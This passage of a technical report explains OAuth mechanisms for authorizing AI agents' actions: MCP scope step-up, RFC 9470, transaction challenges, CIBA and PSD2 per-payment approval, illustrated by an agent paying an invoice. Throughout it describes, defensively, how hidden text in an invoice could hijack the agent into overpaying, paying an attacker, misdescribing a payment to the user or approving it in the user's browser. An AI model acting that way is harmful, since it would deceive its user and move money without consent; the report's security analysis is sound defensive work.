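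A policy also keeps no record of earlier payments. A sample policy in the March version allows any number of purchases of up to $50 each. The Alder policy likewise permits any number of €240 payments unless the bank supplies a count of earlier ones and the policy checks it.

Liu and colleagues' March version also contains precautions for servers that run code written by clients. The authorization server must reject policies that use dangerous functions, such as those that contact other websites. The draft recommends limiting a policy inside the request to 4 KB, because clients normally send their token in a web request's headers, and many network devices reject requests with more than 8 KB of headers. A longer policy can stay on the authorization server while the token carries a reference to it.

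The Rego draft is an individual submission that the working group has not adopted, and it expires on 11 December 2026. The plain object is better for a payment with a known amount and payee, because the bank can check its fields directly and turn them into a sentence the user can read. A policy makes more sense for conditions that no existing type covers, such as the hub's weekday schedule, if the service that enforces the policy also supplies the template.

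## Asking for more permission in the middle of a task

Suppose the user has connected the bank account with permission only to read it, under the scope `accounts:read`. The agent finds Alder's invoice, compares it with the quote and sends the bank a payment order, which the bank's payment service refuses. A bare refusal would end the task, so a resource server can add what the client must obtain before it tries again. Engineers call this a step-up. The bank could have three different reasons for refusing:

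| Error code | The bank's objection | What the client should obtain |
|---|---|---|
| `insufficient_scope` | The token lacks the scope for payments | A token with more scopes |
| `insufficient_user_authentication` | The user logged in too long ago, or by too weak a method | A token based on a new login |
| `transaction_authorization_required` | This payment needs its own approval | A token for this payment alone |

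The first two codes come from published standards, RFC 6750 and RFC 9470, and the third comes from a 2026 draft. The server sends each code in the `WWW-Authenticate` HTTP header. A client has to read the code because the status number alone doesn't identify the problem. A missing scope produces status 403, but the other two refusals use 401, which servers also return for an expired token. A client that responded to either of those two refusals by renewing its token would be refused again.

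### When the token lacks a scope

The agent's order and the bank's refusal might look like this:

```http
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.bank.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...

HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="payments:write",
  resource_metadata="https://api.bank.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The `scope` field names what the order requires, and the last field links to a document that identifies the bank's authorization server. MCP builds its step-up flow on this refusal. In the July 2026 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol gives the client four steps:

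1. Read the required scopes from the refusal.
2. Add them to the scopes that the client requested earlier.
3. Send the user through the authorization flow again with the combined list.
4. Repeat the original request, and give up after a few failures.

When the server refuses a request because it lacks permission, it should list all the scopes the operation needs at once. If paying an invoice required two new scopes and the bank listed them one at a time, the user would face two consent screens. The server may also choose the scopes based on the request's contents, so a bank could require `payments:large` only for orders above €1,000.

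A refresh token cannot replace the third step, because it yields only the same scope or a narrower one. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an article from a company that sells login software, mentions bug reports about clients that get this wrong: they hold a valid refresh token and never show the user the request for more permission.

Earlier versions of MCP did not tell the client to combine old and new scopes. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes the problem this caused when WunderGraph, which makes software for connecting APIs, tested the example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit. WunderGraph's server offered one tool that read employee records, which required `employees:read`, and another that changed them, which required `employees:write`. The client connected with the first scope and read the records. When it tried to change one, the server refused and named `employees:write`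 as the required scope. The client obtained a token with that scope but without `employees:read`, so its next read failed. It then went back for `employees:read` and lost `employees:write`. The cycle repeated without end, and the browser kept opening for the user to authorize again.

The immediate cause was a line of code that replaced the stored list of scopes instead of adding to it. The specification also contributed, because it called for the server to repeat the scopes that the client already held, so that a simple client could request exactly the list in the refusal. RFC 6750 instead calls for the server to name the scope needed for the requested resource. Soormally argues that a server should not have to inspect the client's token and reconstruct its history, since the client already has that information. WunderGraph's server therefore names only the missing scope by default, with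 a setting that adds the old ones for clients that still overwrite them.

The July 2026 version settles the question as WunderGraph had proposed. The server describes what the current operation needs, and the client keeps track of everything else.

### How permissions accumulate

Combining scopes ends the loop, but the client's token now gains scopes with every step-up. Suppose that over several months the user asks the agent to check a balance, pay a bill, add a new payee and raise the daily transfer limit. The agent steps up three times and ends with `accounts:read`, `payments:write`, `payees:write` and `limits:write`. The user had a good reason to approve each scope, but with all four, hidden text in the next invoice could lead the agent to add the attacker as a payee, raise the limit and empty the account. MCP's flow has no step for dropping scopes, so a client that starts with few can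 still end up with one of the "god tokens" that Chen and colleagues warn about.

The specification is also inconsistent about which old scopes to keep. In one passage, the client includes the scopes the user previously granted, but the steps of the flow start from those the client previously requested. The two lists differ when the user has declined a scope, as Cloudflare's optional scopes allow. A client that followed the steps would request the declined scope again at every step-up, and the user could approve it by accident in a longer list.

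A client can avoid accumulating permissions in one token by holding several tokens. *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto* (Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a client that keeps its old token for routine requests, obtains a stronger one for a special request, and selects the right token each time. The bank's client could keep `accounts:read` in one token and discard the token with `payments:write` after the payment. The client then has to keep track of more tokens, and the user has to give a new approval for the next payment.

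Alternatively, the client can keep a refresh token that covers all four scopes and use it to get a narrow access token for each request. That limits the damage if an access token leaks. It also limits what a hijacked agent can do, but only if ordinary program code holds the refresh token and decides which scopes the agent gets. An agent that can use the refresh token can request a broader access token.

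### When the login is too old or too weak

A bank that has already granted `payments:write` has no missing scope to complain about. It may still want evidence that the user is present before it moves money. RFC 9470, the *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, provides a refusal for this case:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
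  error_description="A recent two-factor login is required",
  max_age="300",
  acr_values="two-factor"
```

The `max_age` value is the longest acceptable time since the user last logged in, here five minutes. The `acr_values` field lists acceptable kinds of login, using names shared by the bank's servers. The client copies both values into a new authorization request. The authorization server makes the user log in again and issues a token that records the time and method of that login. The agent then repeats its order, and the payment service checks both.

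This check matters more for agents than for ordinary applications. WorkOS gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a permission the user granted three hours earlier. The scope is sufficient, so nothing in the token prevents the deletion. An agent's connection can also last for days while the client renews its tokens, but the renewed tokens keep the original login time. A workflow that pauses overnight resumes the next morning using the previous day's login.

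Developers often use "step-up" for both a wider scope and a stronger login. WorkOS warns that confusing the two is dangerous because a client that responded to a stale login by requesting more scopes would gain permissions just when the server had reason to doubt that anyone was watching. MCP's July specification includes the refusal for missing scopes but not the one for stale or weak logins. WorkOS regards this as a deliberate choice to keep the protocol simple, though it would like MCP to add RFC 9470.

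A new login proves that the user was present, but not that they approved a particular payment. The user might log in because the agent has asked to pay a plumber, and the resulting token could again permit any payment for an hour. If hidden text in the invoice leads the agent to order a payment of €2,400, the login will be recent enough to pass the check. A shorter `max_age` narrows the window but makes the user log in more often. At 300 seconds, an agent paying bills all afternoon could interrupt the user every five minutes, and the user would still not have approved any amount.

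WorkOS advises services to build their own approval step that ties each approval to the user, a recent login and a hash of the operation's exact arguments. Without the hash, an agent could get approval for a harmless operation and use it for a harmful one.

### When this payment needs its own approval

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for the OAuth working group, would standardise such a step. It lets a resource server refuse an operation, sign a description of it, and demand a token that covers only that operation, called a per-action token in this report.

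The draft distinguishes the agent, which attempts the operation, from the client, which deals with the authorization server. In the Alder task, the agent is the part that the language model controls, and the client is the application around it. When the agent sends its order, it adds the header `Accept-Txn-Challenge: ?1` to signal that its client can handle the procedure. The payment service replies:

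```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="transaction_authorization_required",
  error_description="This payment needs approval",
  transaction_challenge="eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIs..."
```

The long string is the challenge, a JWT that the payment service has signed with its private key. Its fields might read:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://api.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://login.bank.example",
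  "iat": 1796468400,
  "exp": 1796468700,
  "jti": "challenge-7f31",
  "txn": "payment-58213",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "payment_initiation",
      "locations": ["https://api.bank.example/payments"],
      "actions": ["initiate"],
      "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "240.00"},
      "creditorName": "Alder Plumbing",
      "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02120300000000202051"}
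    }
  ],
  "reason": "Payments ordered by software need the account holder's approval.",
  "act": {"sub": "invoice-agent"}
}
```

The first two fields identify the payment service and the authorization server that should handle the approval. The challenge expires after five minutes. `jti` identifies the challenge itself, while `txn` identifies the payment and will appear again in the token. The payment details use the RAR format, `reason` explains the refusal to a person, and `act` names the agent that placed the order. The rest of the procedure runs as follows:

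1. The agent passes the challenge to the client without changing it. It may add a description of its own, but the client must treat that as advisory.
2. The client checks the signature against the payment service's published key, and checks the issuer, the expiry time and the intended authorization server. It can then show the payment to the user, who may stop here.
3. The client sends the challenge to a new address at the authorization server, the transaction authorization endpoint.
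4. The authorization server repeats the checks. It also makes sure that it recognises the payment service and that this client may request such approvals.
5. The authorization server works out who has to approve the payment and asks that person.
6. Meanwhile, the client asks for the result every five seconds or at whatever interval the server has set. It receives `authorization_pending` until the approver decides, and `access_denied` if the answer is no.
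7. After approval, the authorization server issues an access token that carries the `txn` value and the approved details. The client gives the token to the agent.
8. The agent sends the order again with the new token.
9. The payment service compares the order with the approved details, checks the `txn` value and the agent's identity, and pays Alder.

In step 2, the user can refuse before the authorization server learns anything about the operation. This makes little difference at a bank that runs both servers. It matters more if a hospital uses an outside company's authorization server and the challenge describes a medical record.

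The approver in step 5 doesn't have to be the person who gave the agent its task. If the invoice belonged to a small business, the owner's assistant could ask an agent to pay it, and the authorization server could send the approval request to the owner. Rosomakho and colleagues also mention administrators who approve access to regulated data and managers who approve software releases. A fresh login under RFC 9470 could not get another person's approval, because it reauthenticates the user the token already represents.

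In step 7, the authorization server may narrow the permission but must not broaden it. The draft's sample token lasts 120 seconds. The draft recommends single-use tokens for operations that have a large impact or a further effect when repeated, but as with any RAR token, the service has to keep the record needed to enforce this. The `act` field prevents one agent from using an approval that another agent obtained.

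A bank that adopts this procedure does not need to grant the agent `payments:write`. The agent can hold `accounts:read` indefinitely and receive a per-action token for each payment, so its standing permissions do not grow. If the agent leaves out the `Accept-Txn-Challenge` header, the draft forbids the bank to send a challenge unless it has learned in some other way that the client supports challenges. When the bank cannot send a challenge, it should refuse the payment, because if it skipped the approval instead, a hijacked agent could avoid approval by omitting the header.

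Between May and June, the draft changed the kind of token the agent receives. The version of 3 May, which Rosomakho (2026) wrote alone, returned a transaction token, a short-lived signed token that other specifications use to carry a request's details between services inside an organisation. The agent would have sent it in a separate `Txn-Token` header, beside its original access token. The June version, which has three more authors, returns an ordinary access token with authorization details, and the agent sends only that. The June draft's stated reason is that services can then reuse their existing methods for checking access tokens and for tying them to a cryptographic key. It also acknowledges that this reuse carries a risk. If a payment service accepted the new token as a general one, without comparing its details with the order, an approval for €240 would cover some other payment.

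### What the bank's signature adds

Many agent applications already ask the user to confirm an action. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, points out that the agent often asks this question locally and that the service cannot verify the answer. If hidden text caused the Alder agent to attempt a €2,400 payment, the agent could ask the user "Pay €240 to Alder Plumbing?", receive a yes, and send the bank an order for €2,400. The bank would receive a valid token but no record of the question the user answered.

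With a transaction challenge, the agent can't show the user one payment and make another, because the payment service writes the description from the order it has received. The approval page for a €2,400 order therefore shows €2,400. If the agent alters the figure in the challenge, the signature check fails. If it orders €240, obtains the token and then changes the order to €2,400, the payment service finds that the order doesn't match the approved details. The bank does not sign the ready-made object in Zehavi's draft, so that object gives the authorization server no proof of where the description came from.

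The signature cannot make the order correct. If the invoice contains the attacker's account number, the bank will sign an accurate description of a payment to the attacker. The bank still has to check the payee's name against the account, as it would with an unsigned object. An agent could also fill the payment reference with the attacker's text, such as "Revised quote accepted by phone", and the signature would cover that text once the bank copied it into the challenge. A careful bank would show the user which fields it has verified and which came from the agent.

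The description also cannot show whether the invoice matches the quote, because the bank never receives the quote. The user has to remember the €240 or look it up, and the agent's messages can influence the user's judgement. Before the approval page opens, the agent could tell the user that Alder had found a second leak and that €2,400 was the agreed price. The draft prevents the client from using such a message as the description of the payment, but the user may still believe it.

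An agent that controls the user's browser poses a more direct threat because it might approve a payment in the user's place. The authorization server can return a web address for the approval page, and if the browser is already logged in to the bank, the agent could open the page and press the button. The bank can prevent this by requiring a step the agent cannot perform, such as a fingerprint on the user's phone.

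The authorization server also relies on the signing service to describe the operation honestly. A fraudulent shop that could charge the customer without asking another service could sign a description of a €20 order and then charge €200. The draft requires the authorization server to recognise the resource server and be willing to issue tokens for it. This excludes unknown services, but an accepted service can still describe its own operations misleadingly.

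### An earlier proposal with a wider aim

The June 2025 draft by Lombardo and colleagues proposed a single error code, `insufficient_authorization`, for many more kinds of refusal. A resource server could use it to request a missing scope, a set of authorization details, or an additional field in the token, such as the user's email address. It could also use the code to reject the way the client had identified itself or obtained its token. The server put its instructions in the body of the refusal, in AuthZEN's format for a policy engine's responses. In one example, the server requests authorization details covering a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A".

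For a payment, this looks much like the later transaction challenge, but the server does not sign the description, so the authorization server cannot tell whether an agent has altered it in transit. The draft also does not define what the client should do next. The client has to work out which OAuth procedure would resolve the refusal, and an agent using an unfamiliar service could easily choose the wrong one.

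Lombardo (2026) explained in a message to the working group's mailing list why the proposal had been difficult. Reviewers wanted a formal account of all the challenges a server might send, but the range was too wide to define easily. They also objected to putting the instructions in the body, because protocols such as MCP use the body for their own messages. That left the header, which has much less room. In Lombardo's view, Rosomakho made the problem easier by dealing only with transactions.

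The narrower draft's challenge also travels in a header, so it faces the same size limit. The Alder challenge would be about 1 KB. A payroll run with 50 payments, at roughly 200 bytes each, would need about 10 KB, and encoding it for the header would add a third. Many servers and network devices would reject a header that long. The bank could include a link to further information in the challenge, but under the draft's default rules that information must not override the signed details. Large batches would therefore need a compact description, such as a total and a hash of the payment list, which would be harder for the approver to check.

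Lombardo was replying to Judith Kahrer, who had announced another kind of challenge on 19 May 2026. In her proposal, the authorization server challenges the client before issuing a token. It might require an unfamiliar client to provide evidence of what it is, or require an agent to show that the user currently wants the access it has requested. Kahrer compares this to multi-factor authentication for clients. It could help when no user is available, although an agent's own description of its task would be weak evidence after a prompt injection.

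All these proposals compete for the working group's time. At a meeting on 1 June, George Fletcher, one of Lombardo's co-authors, reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, according to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). The chair replied that already adopted documents would come first, and that new ones needed mailing-list discussion and people who intended to deploy them. IETF (2026) lists slides about the transaction challenge for the July meeting's session on the 23rd. In August, DeCock still called it an early draft. The group held further meetings in September to examine whether OAuth's older assumptions suit agents. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussion there does not amount to acceptance. Rosomakho and colleagues submitted the June version of the transaction challenge as an individual proposal,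 and it expires on 27 December 2026.

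## Getting approval from a user who is not at the screen

An authorization server normally requests consent in the user's browser. This doesn't work if the agent finds Alder's invoice while the user is on a train with their laptop closed. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets the client request that the authorization server contact the user on another device, usually a phone. The OpenID Foundation published it in September 2021 as an extension of OpenID Connect, a login layer built on OAuth.

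*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a call centre identifying a caller, a bank teller identifying a customer, and a shopper approving a payment at a till. In each case the user is awake and expects the prompt, which is often not true of an agent's user.

### The request and the prompt

To get approval for the Alder payment, the client could send the bank's authorization server this request, shown without web encoding or the client's own credentials:

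```http
POST /bc-authorize HTTP/1.1
Host: login.bank.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

scope=openid
&id_token_hint=eyJhbGciOi...
&binding_message=K7QM2
&requested_expiry=120
&authorization_details=[{"type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "240.00"},
  "creditorName": "Alder Plumbing",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02120300000000202051"}}]
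```

The server has no browser session from which to identify the user, so the client must send exactly one hint. A `login_hint` can be a phone number, email address or account number. A `login_hint_token` carries the user's identity in a token, which its issuer should sign. The Alder request uses an `id_token_hint`, an ID token (a signed statement of who logged in) that the bank gave this client when the user first connected the account.

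The `binding_message` is a short text that should appear both on the phone and wherever the user is using the client, so that the user can check that both belong to the same request. `requested_expiry` is the number of seconds the client is asking to keep the request open.

CIBA doesn't define `authorization_details`, but it allows extensions to add parameters. As in the ordinary flow, a bank without RAR support could ignore the payment details, so the client has to check that the token response includes them.

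The flow then continues as follows:

1. The authorization server authenticates the client and uses the hint to find the user.
2. It immediately returns an `auth_req_id`, which identifies the pending request. It also returns `expires_in`, the request's lifetime in seconds, and usually `interval`, the minimum number of seconds between the client's enquiries. If the server leaves out the interval, the client must use five seconds.
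3. The server prompts the user's phone. The user logs in there, for example with a fingerprint, and approves or refuses.
4. The client learns the result and, if the user has approved, receives an access token.

When a client registers with the server, it chooses one of three ways to learn the result:

- **Poll:** the client keeps asking the server, which answers `authorization_pending` until the user decides.
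- **Ping:** the server sends the `auth_req_id` to a web address that the client has registered, and the client then collects the token.
- **Push:** the server sends the token itself to that address.

Ping and push need an address that the bank can reach over the internet. An agent that runs on the user's laptop usually has none, so it has to poll.

### How long the request stays open

Suppose the bank returns an `expires_in` of 120 seconds and an `interval` of 5 seconds. The client can poll 120 ÷ 5 = 24 times. If the user hasn't answered by then, the next poll returns `expired_token` and the payment fails. A client that starts polling at 5 seconds makes its 24th poll just as the request expires, and could miss an approval that the user gave at 118 seconds. If it starts at 4 seconds, its 24th poll comes at 119 seconds, before the request expires.

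An approval request that expires after two minutes may be enough for a user on a train, but not for one who has gone to bed. If the user sleeps for eight hours, the request must stay valid for at least 28,800 seconds, plus some time to read it. An agent that sent one two-minute request after another instead would prompt the user's phone 240 times by morning.

| Lifetime | How the client learns the result | Enquiries before expiry |
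|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | Polling every 5 seconds | 24 |
| 28,800 seconds | Polling every 5 seconds | 5,760 |
| 28,800 seconds | Long polling, 30 seconds each | 960 |
| 28,800 seconds | Ping | None until the server sends its notification |

In long polling, the server holds each request open until it has a result or about 30 seconds have passed. If a client polls too often, the server can return `slow_down`, and the client must then add at least five seconds to its polling interval.

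The client can request that the approval request stay open for 28,800 seconds (eight hours), but the server sets the actual limit. ConnectID (2026), a CIBA profile for an Australian identity scheme, sets a default of 300 seconds. A long wait doesn't require a long-lived access token, because in poll and ping modes the bank can keep the request open overnight and issue a two-minute token when the client collects the result.

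### What can change before the answer comes

While the request is pending, the agent can suspend the payment and do other work that doesn't depend on it. Ordinary program code should store the `auth_req_id` and the exact payment order, because the agent's conversation may have ended or moved on by morning. If the invoice isn't urgent, the client could also wait until morning to send the request.

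If an agent requests approval at 11 p.m. and the user approves at 7 a.m., the request may be out of date. In the meantime, Alder may have emailed a corrected invoice for €220, or the user may have paid the bill by hand. The bank can check that the order matches the approved details, but it can't see that a newer invoice has arrived. For a hotel booking, the price may have changed. If the user approved exactly €180 and the room now costs €195, the approval doesn't cover it and the agent has to ask again.

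The client should check the mailbox and the account's recent payments before it uses the token. Rereading the mailbox exposes the agent to any new text an attacker has sent, so the check should be able to cancel the payment but not alter it. If the amount or account needs to change, the client should discard the approval and request another.

CIBA has no message for withdrawing a request. If the user pays Alder manually at midnight, the old prompt may still be on their phone in the morning. If they approve it, the client can only ignore the approval.

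### Prompts the user did not cause

In the ordinary OAuth flow, the user's browser arrives at the authorization server, which is some evidence that the user started the process. A CIBA request comes from the client alone, so it lacks that evidence. If a shop's client accepts any phone number that a visitor types in, an attacker can enter someone else's number and trigger a prompt on that person's phone.

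Tonge, Heenan and colleagues (2019) warn in *Financial-grade API* that an attacker could do this to large numbers of people, causing distress and possibly fraud. Their August 2019 draft, usually called FAPI-CIBA, is a stricter version of CIBA for banks and similar services. CIBA and FAPI-CIBA offer several defences, some of which suit agents better than others.

A **user code** is a secret, such as a PIN, that the user gives the client before each request. The client must not store the code, so it cannot make a request while the user is asleep. Fernandez and colleagues suggest waiving this requirement for clients that have already established a secure session with the user.

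If the bank accepts only an earlier ID token (`id_token_hint`) to identify the user, a client can prompt only people who have logged in through that client before. This works for the Alder agent because its user connected the bank account weeks ago.

The user's phone can produce a **single-use identifier**, for example as a QR code, for the client to scan. Tonge and colleagues strongly recommend single-use identifiers, but expect that many servers will have to accept ID tokens because single-use identifiers are so inconvenient. An absent user would have to produce the identifier in advance.

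None of these measures stops a hijacked agent, because it sends its requests through the genuine client and names the genuine user. The user can then detect the problem only from the content of the approval prompt.

A fraudster can also time a request to coincide with a real one, so that a user expecting one prompt about a payment receives two that ask for similar access. Tonge and colleagues point out that the user can then tell them apart only by comparing binding messages. A shopper at a till can compare the code on the terminal with the one on the phone. The user on the train sees only the phone, and can't check `K7QM2` against anything unless the agent's application has also sent that code in a chat message. The user of a long-running agent doesn't know when to expect a prompt, which makes a false one easier to believe.

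### What the prompt leaves out

Fernandez and colleagues recommend a short binding message with simple characters, because some devices have small displays. They suggest a random code, which can help a user match two screens but doesn't describe the payment. ConnectID instead makes the message mandatory and uses it to state the purpose of the request. "Pay Alder 240 EUR" would help an absent user more than a code, but it omits the account number, which the attacker changed.

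The client also writes the message. If hidden text has taken over the agent and the application lets the agent choose the wording, the phone could show "Pay Alder 240 EUR" above a request for €2,400. The bank should therefore build the approval prompt from the `authorization_details` and treat the client's message as a label. If the request follows a transaction challenge, the bank's payment service will already have signed those details.

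FAPI-CIBA requires either a binding message or enough detail in the request to make it unique. The login server described in idp-server's *FAPI CIBA Profile* applies this rule by requiring a binding message whenever a request has no `authorization_details`. Tonge and colleagues' own sample request contains both. When decoded, it is a request for a payment of £165.88 to ACME Inc, with an account number and the binding message "S24R".

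FAPI-CIBA also bans push mode, because clients normally have to authenticate themselves to collect a token and push mode departs from that practice. The profile requires the client to sign each request, which gives the bank a record of what the client asked for. The signed request may be valid for at most 60 minutes, which limits how late the client can deliver it but not how long the user may take to answer. Only clients that can keep credentials secret may use the profile, so an agent installed on a laptop may have to work through its developer's server.

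Banks also lose some of their usual fraud signals, because the browser in which the task began no longer connects to their server. FAPI-CIBA has an optional `request_context` field in which the client can report details such as the location of the device that started the request. The bank could compare this with the phone's location. That works for a petrol pump because the user is standing beside it, but an agent in a data centre will nearly always be far from its user.

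### Other ways to reach the user

OAuth's device flow, introduced for televisions and other equipment without a keyboard, also lets the user approve on a separate device. The client displays a short code and a web address, and the user opens the address on a phone and enters the code. Unlike in CIBA, the client doesn't have to provide a hint about who the user is, because the user self-identifies, according to a comparison by Authrim, a login product that supports CIBA. But the code has to reach a user who isn't looking at the client, and an attacker can send a victim a code from the attacker's own session.

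The agent could instead text or email the user an ordinary authorization link. This needs no new protocol, and the bank sees the browser in which the user approves. But the message looks much like phishing. The client also can't rely on its usual check that the browser returning from the bank is the one it sent there, because the user opens the link on another device.

The June 2026 draft *Deferred Token Response* (Jacobsen, de Oliveira Niero and Gerber, 2026) lets the authorization server decide that a request needs more time. The client adds `completion_mode=deferred` to an ordinary token request. The server can then issue a token at once or return `authorization_pending` with a `deferral_code`, which the client uses to ask again later. In the draft's example, the deferral code lasts three hours (10,800 seconds), and the client can ask once a minute. A server could set a longer lifetime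 to allow for a user who is asleep.

Polling works much as it does in CIBA, but the client doesn't have to name the approver. The server can choose the account holder, a manager, a fraud analyst or an automated check. In one of Jacobsen and colleagues' examples, an agent needs approval for a purchase above its spending limit. The server contacts the user by phone or email, and the agent works on something else until the user answers.

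The draft also lets the client cancel a request by revoking the deferral code, for example if the user has already paid Alder by hand. The server must then refuse to issue the token, even if the user has just approved. To limit theft during a long wait, the draft requires many clients to prove on each enquiry that they still hold the cryptographic key they started with.

The June draft of Deferred Token Response is an individual submission that expires on 25 December 2026. The IETF lists slides about it for the OAuth working group's session on 24 July. A related IETF draft from May also lets a client resume a token request later, but leaves login and consent to other protocols.

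### Whether CIBA already meets agents' needs

Members of the OAuth working group argued about how agents should get approval from an absent user in July 2025, after Jonathan Rosenberg and Patrick White proposed a new protocol for agents. According to the IETF slides *AI Authorization (AAuth)*, a long-running agent needs a server that can contact the user separately, a way to collect the token later, and plain-language scope descriptions so that its model can choose a scope.

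Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services raised Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) as a possible solution. He described a call in which Alice asks a support agent to renew her insulin prescription. The agent turns her words into a structured request using Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), sends it with a hint that identifies her, and polls for the result while she approves on her phone. Nick Watson of Google agreed that CIBA, with published service metadata, seemed to solve the problem. White (2025) saw some overlap but said CIBA lacked scope descriptions, which he wanted both to help the model choose and to include in the prompt shown to the user.

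Rosenberg objected with the example of Bob, a truck driver who phones a hotel chain's agent from the road to book a room. Bob can talk hands-free but mustn't look at his phone, so he can't answer a CIBA prompt. Rosenberg called CIBA clearly superior where it works, but proposed that the agent identify callers like Bob by personal details such as a date of birth. Two days earlier, Lombardo had criticised this method because such details leak constantly and don't prove who is speaking. He thought even a printed card of codes would be better, with the server requesting the entries at positions such as A-9 and D-16.

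Hardt (2025), who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, objected that CIBA provides authentication, not authorization, and doesn't address how to obtain consent. Parecki (2025) answered that CIBA has a section on obtaining consent. The specification supports Parecki, since it requires the server to obtain an authorization decision once the user has logged in. But it lets each server decide what the prompt contains, and a user who sees only "Approve request from invoice-agent?" has not approved a payment of €240 to Alder.

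CIBA can therefore reach the user on the train if the bank supports it and displays the payment. It can't help Bob while he is driving, and it doesn't specify which permission an agent should request.

Developers can already build approvals for agents on CIBA. Tiernay and Sween (2025), in *Securing Agents with Open Standards*, presented such approvals at a conference for Auth0, a company that sells login software. AI Engineer (2025) describes a version in which the server sends the user a push notification. The user can approve, refuse or possibly ask for more information, though CIBA doesn't define that last option. According to AI Engineer, a workshop later that year covered "Async Auth", also based on CIBA, in which a long-running agent requests approval when it reaches a purchase or another step that the application treats as risky. These presentations are evidence that the method is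 available for agents, but not of how many agents use it or how often users catch a false request.

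## Tying an approval to one payment or a spending limit

CIBA allows a bank to send the user a prompt that names neither the amount nor the payee, but European law forbids this for online payments. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which the EU adopted in 2015, requires the payer's bank to tie each approval to one amount and one payee. The rule has applied since September 2019, making it the longest-running large-scale case of per-transaction approval.

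### What the payer's approval covers

PSD2 requires strong customer authentication (SCA) when a payer starts an electronic payment. The bank must check at least two of three kinds of evidence: something only the user knows (such as a PIN), something only the user has (such as a phone), and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). Like a fresh login under RFC 9470, this shows who is approving but not what they approve.

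For payments over the internet, PSD2 therefore adds dynamic linking. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) gives the higher risk of fraud in such payments as the reason. Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets four conditions:

- The payer sees the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code, which proves the approval to the bank, is specific to that amount and payee.
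- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), banks can use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic proofs. With a signature, the Alder payment might work like this:

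1. The agent orders a payment of €240 to Alder's account.
2. The bank's app on the user's phone shows "Pay €240.00 to Alder Plumbing, account DE02 … 2051".
3. The user approves with a fingerprint, which unlocks a key stored on the phone. The phone signs the amount and the account number, and this signature is the authentication code.
4. The bank checks the signature against the order it is about to carry out, and pays.

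If the agent changes the order to €2,400 after step 3, the signature no longer matches and the bank must refuse. The regulation also lets the bank accept each code only once, so the agent can't use the approval to pay Alder again. RAR, which originated in open banking, leaves that check to the implementer.

A user with many bills can approve them in one batch. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical standards, confirms in an answer on batch payments that the code must then be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Suppose the batch pays Alder €240 and the landlord €1,500. If an attacker swapped the two amounts, the total and the payees would stay the same, so a code calculated from only those values would remain valid. The bank should therefore include each payment in the calculation.

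### When the bank may skip the prompt

A strict rule would have people reaching for their phones to buy a bus ticket. The regulation lets banks skip SCA in several situations:

| Exemption | Limits | The €240 payment to Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value online payment | Up to €30 each, until the payments since the last SCA pass €100 in total or five in number | Too large |
| Contactless payment in a shop | Up to €50 each, until the payments since the last SCA pass €150 in total or five in number | Not in a shop |
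| Trusted payee | The user has put the payee on a list at the bank, using SCA | Exempt if Alder is on the list |
| Recurring payment | Same amount and same payee each time, with SCA for the first | A one-off bill |
| Low-risk online payment | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the bank's fraud rate | Exempt at many banks |

The low-value exemption includes a running total, which an ordinary scope cannot express. An agent that kept making €20 purchases would trigger a new prompt after about €100 or five payments, depending on which limit the bank uses.

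For low-risk credit transfers, the bank's own fraud rate must be no higher than 0.015% for payments up to €100, 0.01% up to €250 and 0.005% up to €500. The limit for the €240 payment is therefore 0.01%. The average rate for credit transfers in the European Economic Area (EEA) was about 0.001% in 2024, so many banks could qualify. But the bank must also check the payment itself for warning signs, and an agent's first payment to a new account might well be one.

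An exemption from SCA removes the prompt, but the payment still needs permission, so the agent's token has to cover it. The bank may still insist on SCA to avoid liability, because under PSD2 a bank that doesn't require it generally bears the loss if the payer never authorised the payment.

The list of trusted payees has no limit on amounts. If the user has listed Alder, the bank could let the agent pay a €2,400 bill to Alder's genuine account without a prompt. A payment to the attacker's account would still need approval because that account isn't on the list, so the attacker's best move is to get it added. Fraudsters already abuse this exemption, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. Hidden text in an invoice could make an agent tell its user that Alder has changed banks and needs adding again.

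### What happened to fraud

The EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB) collect fraud figures from payment providers. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts fraud in the EEA at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from the year before. That was about 0.002% of the value of all payments, a share that had barely changed since 2022. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of the fraud and card payments for €1.3 billion.

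Card payments with SCA had lower fraud rates than those without it. The card fraud rate was also about seventeen times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where SCA may not be required, than for domestic payments, though shops outside the EEA differ from domestic ones in other ways too. Among credit transfers, fraud was more common in those with SCA. The EBA and ECB think this is probably because banks apply SCA to the larger and riskier transfers, so the figures don't measure how much transfer fraud SCA prevented.

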